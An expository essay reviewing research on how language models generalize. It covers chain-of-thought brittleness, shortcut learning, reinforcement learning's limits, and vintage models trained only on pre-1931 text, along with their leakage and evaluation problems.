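Below the threshold, the transformers moved towards ridge regression early in training and away from it later. *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* (Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott, 2026) found a similar sequence in models trained on an artificial grammar. The grammar has 60 words in six categories of ten, and every sentence has one word from each category, in one of two orders. The researchers trained the models on some of the possible sentences and held back others.

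The grammar allows 2 × 10⁶ sentences. A model that knew the grammar perfectly but had memorized no sentences would give each one a probability of one in two million, or log₂(2 × 10⁶) = 20.9 bits. A lower figure for a training sentence means that the model has memorized something about it. Early in training, all three models in the study approached 20.9 bits on both training sentences and new ones. By a million training steps, the smallest model was still close to that figure, but the largest had memorized training sentences at the expense of the general rule, falling below 20.9 bits on them and rising well above it on new ones. These models went over a small data set far more often than is usual in pretraining, so the result is more relevant to repeated training on a small set of exercises than to pretraining.

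### A chain of thought in a two-command world

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) used an artificial world to study chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes intermediate steps before its answer. The world has two main commands. F1 moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, and F2 moves the first letter of a word to the end. The model receives a word and two commands, then writes the result of the first command, followed by the answer.

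| Commands applied to APPL | Intermediate step | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| F1, then F2 | NCCY | CCYN |
| F2, then F1 | PPLA | CCYN |
| F1, then F1 | NCCY | APPL |
| F2, then F2 | PPLA | PLAP |

Models got everything right on combinations they had trained on. Models trained on three of the combinations got both the intermediate step and the answer right on the fourth only 0.01% of the time. A model that had never trained on F1 twice in a row always wrote the correct intermediate step but almost always gave a wrong answer, because it continued as if the second command were F2. A model trained only on F1 followed by F2 always gave the right answer to F2 followed by F1, but with the wrong intermediate step, because it still applied F1 first, as in training, and both orders happen to give the same result.

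Changes in length hurt accuracy just as much. Models trained on four-letter words scored 100% on those and zero on words of two, three, five or six letters, often adding or dropping letters to reach four. Models trained only on two-command problems failed on problems with one command or three. Accuracy also dropped when the researchers changed the format by inserting, deleting or replacing symbols in the question. This test is the hardest to interpret, because deleting a letter from APPL changes the problem itself.

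Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is "a brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They back this up with a theorem, which says that with high probability

test error ≤ training error + 2BΔ + a term that shrinks with more data

B is the largest possible error on one problem, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 to 1. The held-back combinations never occur in training, so Δ is 1 and the theorem's limit on error is at least 2B. No error can exceed B, so in these cases the theorem is consistent with anything from perfect success to complete failure, and the evidence has to come from the experiments.

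These models did not learn the commands as separate operations, but the experiments don't rule out that a model could, because training on only three combinations of two commands does little to encourage it. Raventós and colleagues had similarly found that models trained on only a few tasks failed on new ones. Zhao and colleagues' results also suggest that varied training data helps, since their models handled new lengths better after training on text of varied length. Models also learned a new combination quickly when examples of it made up only about 0.015% of the data.

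Another objection is that conclusions from tiny models may not apply to large ones. Zhao and colleagues found the same failures in models with between 62,000 and three billion weights. They also fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B, which then solved 8.5% and 0.01% of the problems with a new combination of commands. This answers the objection about size, but not the one about variety. Before fine-tuning, the two models gave random answers, as one would expect if they had not been given the commands' meanings, so all they knew about F1 and F2 came from the same narrow exercises. A fairer test of their general abilities would include an explanation of the commands in the prompt. The researchers acknowledge that their world lacks the richness of natural language and that failures in natural language may be subtler.

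### When the shortcut is simpler than the rule

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation for why a model that can learn the general rule may learn something else. The paper's models evaluate nested expressions such as add(square(double(2)), 1), in which each inner result feeds the next operation. An ordinary model can see all its earlier work while it writes. If an inner result happens to equal the final answer throughout the training data, the model can learn to copy that result instead of doing the calculation.

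Their theory assumes a learner that chooses the shortest rule consistent with its training data. For problems from the same distribution, a standard result limits the error of such a rule:

error ≤ (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / n

L is the length of the rule in bits, n is the number of training examples, and δ is the chance that the limit fails. For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and a δ of 1%, the error is at most 0.7%. The limit holds whether the rule is the real one or a shortcut, so an ordinary test can't distinguish between them. Distinguishing them requires problems where the shortcut gives a different answer.

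Yang and colleagues compared an ordinary model with a recursive one, which solves each subproblem in a separate context and returns only the answer. On problems like those in training, the recursive model learned from fewer examples, but the ordinary model caught up. On problems only modestly longer, the ordinary model's accuracy collapsed while the recursive model stayed accurate. The ordinary model could represent the correct rule, but the training data did not require it to learn that rule.

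The same preference for simplicity may explain the threshold in linear regression. A list of memorized tasks gets longer with every task, while the formula for ridge regression does not, so beyond some number of tasks the general method is simpler. A smaller transformer switched to the general method earlier, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks, as it would if it had less room for a list. In the two-command world, by contrast, there were only three combinations to memorize, which was easy.

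### Does reinforcement learning add anything?

All these models learned from examples that someone else had produced. In reinforcement learning, a model also learns from its own attempts, and researchers disagree about whether this can give it new abilities. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that the methods then in use did not. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning by pass@k, or success within k attempts. If a model makes n attempts at a problem and c are correct, the estimate for that problem is

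pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. With two correct attempts out of 256, pass@1 is only 0.8%, but pass@128 is 75%. A high k therefore reveals solutions that a model can find but rarely does.

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B on 821 competition problems that it had not trained on.

| Reinforcement learning | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
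|---|---|---|
| None | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Training nearly tripled the success rate on a single attempt, but the base model solved at least as many problems when both models had 256 attempts. The base model eventually solved 23 of the 30 questions on the 2024 AIME contest, including all 19 that the trained model solved. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this, because the researchers read the base model's correct answers to 25 of the hardest grade-school problems it had solved and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's worked solutions did raise the share of problems solved at every number of attempts.

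Some of the base models' success may have come from memorization, since Qwen2.5's training data included much of MATH-500, one of the study's benchmarks. But Yue and colleagues found the same pattern with Llama 3.1 8B and on programming problems, so memorization is unlikely to explain all of it. There is good evidence that reinforcement learning did not expand the range of problems these models could solve. The evidence that it narrows that range is weaker, because the range shrank only slightly until training had gone on for a long time.

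### Problems just out of reach

The results of reinforcement learning depend heavily on which problems the model practices. Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025; not the Zhang and Yue mentioned earlier) tested this in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, using artificial word problems so that they had full control over the data. They pretrained models with 100 million weights on problems that took two to ten arithmetic operations, then applied reinforcement learning to problems of different lengths. They counted an answer as correct only if every step was right, to exclude lucky guesses at the final answer.

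On problems of up to ten operations, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128, as Yue and colleagues had found. Training on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the base model could occasionally solve, raised pass@128 both on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20 operations. The gains disappeared when the training problems were too hard. These results largely reconcile the two sides. Standard mathematics and programming benchmarks cover material the base model already learned in pretraining, so it can solve them given many attempts, while harder or less familiar problems leave more room for improvement.

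The model also needed to see some simple problems from a setting during pretraining. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the pretraining data came from a second setting, such as teachers in schools instead of animals in zoos, and included only two-operation problems from it. When these problems made up 0.1% of the data or less, later reinforcement learning failed in the second setting. At 1%, it worked, even on problems with 20 operations.

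Researchers still disagree about whether models that know individual skills can learn to combine them through reinforcement learning alone. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, report that reinforcement learning taught models to combine string operations they already knew. In *Select and Improve*, however, reinforcement learning on chains of three to five problems helped only if the model had first seen worked examples of two-problem chains. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) found a similar result with chains of four string operations. Direct reinforcement learning stayed below 3%, while a model first trained on examples of combined operations started at about 40% and reached about 50%.

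A likely reason is that reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce if every attempt fails. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, got around this using puzzles in a programming notation they had invented. The model has to write a program for a factory that accepts or rejects robots according to the colors on their tapes, for instance accepting any robot whose tape contains green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B solved none of the 100 test puzzles in 128 attempts each, and rewarding only complete solutions taught it nothing. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test case a program passed, before switching back to rewarding only complete solutions. For about 450 more steps the model solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles, and then its success rate rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

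This is strong evidence that the base model does not set a fixed limit on what a trained model can do. The notation was new, but the puzzles resemble finite-state machines, a standard topic in computer science, so the model may have recombined familiar ideas. Sun and colleagues also found that trained models continued to struggle with problems that needed a qualitatively different approach. *OMEGA* (2025) reports near-zero accuracy on most such problems in mathematics.

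### Learning from checked attempts

Sun and colleagues' model learned to write factory programs through reinforcement learning, in which a program checked its attempts and training adjusted its weights based on the results. The model could not have copied the factory programs from human text, because nobody had written anything in that notation. Before reinforcement learning, it also failed to produce them in 128 attempts. Self-generated experience is therefore a third source of competence, besides human text and whatever a model works out at the time of use.

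The base model must have given the right programs some probability, but this shows little, because a language model gives some probability to every possible text. Yue and colleagues themselves note that random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. A solution the base model could write may still be too unlikely to find in practice. Suppose a solution takes ten correct choices and the base model gets each one right a tenth of the time. It would find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts. If partial credit raises each chance to nine tenths, the model will succeed about 35% of the time.

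Language models still rely heavily on human text. AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go without human examples, but there are vastly more possible texts than moves in Go, and a language model that started from random weights would hardly ever write anything worth rewarding. Yue and colleagues argue that pretraining both helps and limits a model, because it makes sensible attempts likely and unusual ones rare. In *LongZero* (2026), however, models generated their own practice tasks, which improved two Qwen3 models' average scores on tests of reasoning over long documents.

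Training on artificial worlds can also improve how models handle real material. *Learning from Synthetic Data Improves Multi-hop Reasoning* (2026) trained models on questions about fictional worlds that shared no facts with reality, and the models became better at real questions that require combining several facts. The fictional facts could not have helped answer the real questions, so the models must have improved at combining facts.

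Tests of novelty are harder to interpret when a model has learned from experience it generated itself. Even if a solution appears in no human text, as with the proofs of 2026, the model could still have practiced the necessary techniques on thousands of similar problems. When a model first solves a new type of puzzle during training, it has found something that its data did not contain. By the time a user gives it another puzzle of that type, it may be relying on practice that a search of human writing would not reveal.

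## Models trained only on old text

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date, so it can learn about law, algebra and cookery but not about anything invented later. If the texts are dated correctly, the cutoff removes a whole subject at once. An artificial world can also exclude a subject completely, but a model trained in one learns about little beyond that world.

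In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) presented the largest vintage model they knew of at the time. It has 13 billion weights and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They also trained a "modern twin" on web text. The twin has the same architecture and used the same amount of computation, according to the team's model page (talkie-lm, *talkie 13b*). The main difference between the two models is therefore the text they were trained on.

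### Python without any code in the training text

No programming language like Python existed in 1930. Levine and colleagues tested whether vintage models could learn some Python from examples in the prompt. They used HumanEval, in which each problem gives the first line of a function and a description of what it should do. The model has to write the rest. The prompt also contained a few complete Python functions, chosen at random. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem and got credit if at least one was correct.

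The researchers ran this test on vintage models of several sizes, each paired with a web-trained model of the same architecture. The vintage models did far worse, though they improved slowly and steadily with scale. Every correct program they wrote was either a single simple line, such as one that adds two inputs, or a small edit of an example in the prompt.

The gap between the vintage and web-trained models mostly shows how useful it is to have read code, which the web-trained models had. The vintage models' scores are better evidence about generalization, because familiarity with Python can't explain any of their successes. Those successes are evidence of in-context learning, but of a very limited kind. Modern models that write programs in scarce languages already know other programming languages, whereas the vintage models knew none.

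### One changed character

The best of the published solutions involves a cipher. The prompt contained a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model had to write the function that decodes it. These are the central parts of the two programs:

| Function | Calculation for each letter |
|---|---|
| Encoding (given) | `(ord(ch) + 5 - ord("a")) % 26` |
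| Decoding (written by the model) | `(ord(ch) - 5 - ord("a")) % 26` |

In Python, `ord` gives a character's numeric code, so subtracting the code of "a" gives the letter's position, from 0 for "a" to 25 for "z". Then `% 26` takes the remainder after division by 26, which makes the alphabet wrap around. The encoder turns "c", at position 2, into "h", at position 7, and the decoder turns it back. The model copied the whole line and changed one plus sign to a minus.

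Levine and colleagues think this success suggests that the model understands inverse functions. That is plausible, since books from before 1931 explain ciphers and teach that subtraction undoes addition. The model also changed the correct plus sign and left the program's other plus sign alone.

But a single success in 100 attempts would be weak evidence. Suppose a model copied the example with one small random change, and a hypothetical one in 50 such changes gave a working decoder. The model would succeed at least once in 100 attempts about 87% of the time. Levine and colleagues don't report how many attempts succeeded. A matched control would largely settle whether the changes were random. If the model changed the sign far more often when the prompt asked for a decoder than when it asked for something else, random changes could not explain the difference.

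The solution also depends on how Python calculates remainders of negative numbers, which the model had no obvious way of knowing. To decode "b", at position 1, the program subtracts 5 and gets −4. Python gives the remainder of −4 divided by 26 as 22, the position of "w", which is the right answer. In C, the remainder would be −4, and the program would print a punctuation mark. The model may have understood that decoding reverses encoding, but the edit doesn't show that it understood how the program works.

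### The same coding practice for both twins

A follow-up experiment by the developer ricdomolm gave talkie and its twin far more than a few examples. *talkie-1930-coder* describes training talkie on 100,000 records of coding agents working on software problems, and its companion page, *talkie-web-coder*, describes the same training for the twin. This resembles the equal practice that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues proposed for comparing models. Both models then tried to fix 446 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified.

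| Starting model | Bugs fixed in each run (of 446) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 23, 18, 20, 23, 16 | 4.48% |
| Web-trained twin | 31, 23, 23 | 5.75% |

The difference is 1.3 percentage points. With 446 bugs, the 95% interval is about −2 to 4 points if we treat the two sets of results as independent, so the twin may have had no advantage. A model trained on almost nothing written after 1930 learned to repair a few pieces of real software about as well as one trained on the web.

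This is good evidence that pretraining on old text gives a model something general that it can apply to a new subject. The 100,000 records contained plenty of Python, though, so the result isn't evidence of de novo generalization. Both twins also failed more than 94% of the time, so the test can't show much about the harder bugs and could miss a real difference between the twins.

### Questions from the wrong century

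On standard benchmarks, talkie scores lower on average than its twin. Many of the questions require knowledge that nobody had in 1930, and removing them roughly halves the gap. The two models perform similarly on language understanding and numeracy. Levine and colleagues suspect that the rest of the gap comes from badly scanned text and from the subjects the old corpus covers.

The wording of test questions also affects scores. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, tested this with HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most sensible of four ways to continue a description of an everyday event. They kept questions on timeless subjects such as cooking and fishing, then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite some of them in the style of around 1800. "Baking cookies", for instance, could become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The table gives accuracy in percent. TypewriterLM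 is the team's own model, and GPT-1900 is another vintage model.

| Model | Text up to | Modern wording | Old wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 66.2 | 54.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 48.2 | 41.2 |
| talkie | 1930 | 51.2 | 52.3 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 36.2 | 40.0 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 32.3 | 36.0 |

After the questions were rewritten, the modern models lost 7 to 12 points, while TypewriterLM and GPT-1900 gained about four. Harder questions alone should have lowered every model's score, so part of the usual gap between modern and vintage models reflects how familiar the prose is to each model. The lead of Qwen3-4B over talkie, a larger model, fell from 15 points to less than two.

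In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) built a test from texts published between 1831 and 1930. One part compares the probability a model gives to the original answer with the probabilities it gives to wrong or anachronistic answers. Before any post-training, talkie chose correctly on 39.5% of the questions with a missing phrase or sentence, compared with 18.2% for its twin. On questions of knowledge and inference, the figures were 44.0% and 34.1%. When models had to write their own answers, however, vintage models could not compete with commercial ones.

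Here the vintage model is more likely than the modern models to have seen the test. Underwood and colleagues drew many of their texts from a collection of digitized library books, and talkie's corpus builds on work by the organization behind that collection. The researchers checked four modern models for memorization and found no sign of it, but talkie was not among the four. A vintage model is free of contamination only on tests written after its cutoff, so its lead on questions from its own period could come partly from having trained on the same books.

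### Relativity from nineteenth-century physics

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed the much harder test of whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Michael Hla tried something similar in *Machina Mirabilis* (2026) with GPT-1900, the model that Luo and colleagues tested. It has 3.3 billion weights and was trained on text from before 1900. Hla's prompts gave the model the observations that led physicists to quantum theory and relativity, and the model had to explain them.

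Some of the answers partly matched the later theories, but Hla himself was skeptical that they amounted to a discovery, and there are good reasons to agree with him. Someone who knew the outcome had picked the observations in the prompts, whereas physicists in 1900 had to find the ones that mattered among many other unexplained results. Some of the ideas were also already in print. George FitzGerald, for example, had suggested in 1889 that moving objects contract, which later became part of special relativity. A model could therefore have produced a partial answer by recalling or recombining old physics.

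The experiment also used modern models to write some of the data for the model's later training and to grade its answers. A modern model has been trained on text that shows which old assumptions turned out to be wrong, so any physics lessons it writes could hint at relativity through their emphasis, even if they never mention it. A grader trained on the right theory may likewise read it into a vague sentence. To rule this out, an experimenter would need to do the later training on text written in the period itself and use human graders who could compare the answers with what physicists had already proposed.

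A failure would not have shown much either, because the model is weak. Luo and colleagues found that GPT-1900, before post-training, correctly answered 36.7% of an easy set of school science questions and 23.9% of a harder set. Most of the questions have four options, so the second score is about chance. The experiment is a useful first attempt at the design, but it can't show whether a capable model could have found relativity.

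### Later text under an early date

The value of a vintage model depends on its cutoff, and talkie's is imperfect. Levine and colleagues published an exchange in which the model is asked who was president of the United States in 1936. It names Franklin D. Roosevelt, who first won the office in 1932, and lists three of his laws, with some of the dates wrong. The report attributes this knowledge in one place to an earlier version with 7 billion weights and in another to the 13-billion version. It says that the larger model also knows some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

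Later text can get into the corpus because a library's catalog gives the wrong date, or because an old book has a modern introduction or footnotes. The talkie team filtered its corpus with a program that looked for anachronistic phrases in each document. Some later text still got through, and outsiders have had trouble checking how much. In the blog post *Introducing talkie*, Willison (2026) hoped the team would release the training data as well as the model.

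Luo and colleagues took more precautions with TypewriterLM, which they released in June 2026. The model has 7.24 billion weights, and they trained it on 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. They removed library stamps, web addresses, publishers' details and editors' credits, and built the model's token vocabulary from the old text alone.

Even so, the model had learned that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918. The team traced this to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. The catalog listed the whole series under its first year, so later volumes passed the filter. An earlier version had also learned about the Civil Rights Act of 1964, apparently from a House of Representatives journal that started in 1789.

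To compare leaks, Luo and colleagues asked several vintage models about 1,744 historical events. The table gives the percentage of answers that one of Google's Gemini models judged to contain some correct information not in the question.

| Model after post-training | Cutoff | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 53.3 | 0.9 |
| TypewriterLM (287,860 examples) | 1913 | 20.3 | 0.6 |
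| TypewriterLM (1,030 examples) | 1913 | 20.5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 13.5 | 0.2 |

Talkie has the highest leak rate, but this doesn't show that its corpus contains the most later text. A model that can recall only a fifth of the events it was supposed to learn about would also fail to recall most of what had leaked. The counts are also tiny, at about nine events for Talkie (0.9%) and about seven for TypewriterLM (0.6%). The results therefore can't show whether the stricter filtering worked better.

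Another common check measures how surprising a model finds descriptions of events from different years. Surprise is the number of bits the model needs to encode the text, divided by the text's length:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) / number of bytes

For talkie, this figure rises after 1930, especially for events of the 1950s and 1960s. This is expected if the cutoff mostly held, but a small leak can easily go unnoticed in an average. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) gives a clear example with a model of classical Chinese whose training text was meant to stop at 1840.

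For the first corpus, Liu's program dated each book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. It mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. After Liu redated and cleaned the books, events after 1840 were about 38% more surprising to the new model than events up to 1820, relative to a modern model. But an audit of the cleaned corpus found at least four books apparently written after 1840, and a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Liu's tests of the model revealed none of these problems.

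Catalog dates have also missed later text in a Polish corpus. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) describes a corpus of text up to 1918 that had included 13 scans from a lending collection of modern editions. The catalog's dates had flagged none of them. After cleaning, known or possible later text from one of its two sources still made up between 0.04% and 0.38% of the corpus. At the lower share, talkie's corpus would contain about 100 million tokens of later text.

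How much a leak matters depends on the test. Python appeared in 1991, so a misdated book from 1945 could not have taught talkie any Python. The physics test is more vulnerable, because a journal that ran from 1880 to 1920 would contain relativity, and a single volume might be enough to spoil the test. A low average rate of leakage therefore offers little protection, and an experimenter has to search the corpus for the specific discovery being tested.

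### Bad scans and small libraries

All of talkie's text comes from paper, so software had to turn page images into characters. Older software makes many mistakes with worn pages and complicated layouts. In an example from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, "green" comes out as "^reen" and "Dorothy" as "Dor(|tliy".

Levine and colleagues measured how much transcription errors impair learning by training models on different transcriptions of the same old texts. With the same amount of computation, models trained on the raw output of transcription software achieved only 30% of the learning efficiency of models trained on human transcriptions, averaged over 63 tests. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 68%. Newer software based on language models is more accurate, but it sometimes inserts modern facts that the training text is supposed to exclude. The team is therefore building its own transcription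 system.

These scanning errors weaken the comparison between talkie and its twin, which used the same amount of computation but trained on clean digital text. The errors could explain some of the Python gap, since a model that learns language less well would probably also be worse at learning from examples in a prompt. A fairer twin, which nobody seems to have trained, would use web text with all code removed and artificial scanning errors added.

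Old text is also scarce. The Chinchilla scaling laws suggest about 20 tokens for each weight, or 260 billion tokens for talkie's 13 billion weights, which is exactly what it had. Olmo 3 had more than 20 times as many. The shortage is worse in other languages, and Kocur's largest Polish model has only 349 million weights. When a vintage model fails, the reason may therefore be its small size and limited training more than any inability of language models to go beyond their data.

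### Modern teachers for old models

Ordinary post-training data would teach a vintage model modern facts and manners, so the talkie team first used examples from etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. But the team then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge talkie's answers and trained talkie towards the ones Claude rated higher. Claude's average rating of talkie's answers rose from 2.0 to 3.4 on a five-point scale. Finally, the team trained talkie on its conversations with Claude Opus 4.6.

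Levine and colleagues acknowledge that this post-training inevitably makes talkie's behavior less true to its period. Afterward, the 7-billion-parameter version wrote in numbered lists, like a modern website. This problem affects the Python test less, because a model can complete a program after several examples without any post-training.

For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted an answer as training data only if it came from an old document and, apart from common function words, used only words from the source passage. A modern model, Claude Opus, still wrote the first thousand questions to go with these answers, and people then checked the questions for later knowledge. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the better version of TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the time against GPT-1900, which had trained on answers that modern models wrote freely. The strict rule may have made the answers less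 useful, or a modern judge may prefer answers in a modern style.

### Plans for a larger talkie

In April 2026, the talkie team hoped to release a GPT-3-level model that summer. No larger talkie seems to have appeared by early December, and Underwood and colleagues were still testing the 13-billion-weight version in September. The team estimates that it could collect well over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model of about 50 billion weights by the rule of 20 tokens per weight. It expects such a model to match GPT-3.5, which powered the original ChatGPT in 2022. Until someone trains it, nobody can tell whether the slow rise in Python scores will lead to programs longer than one line.
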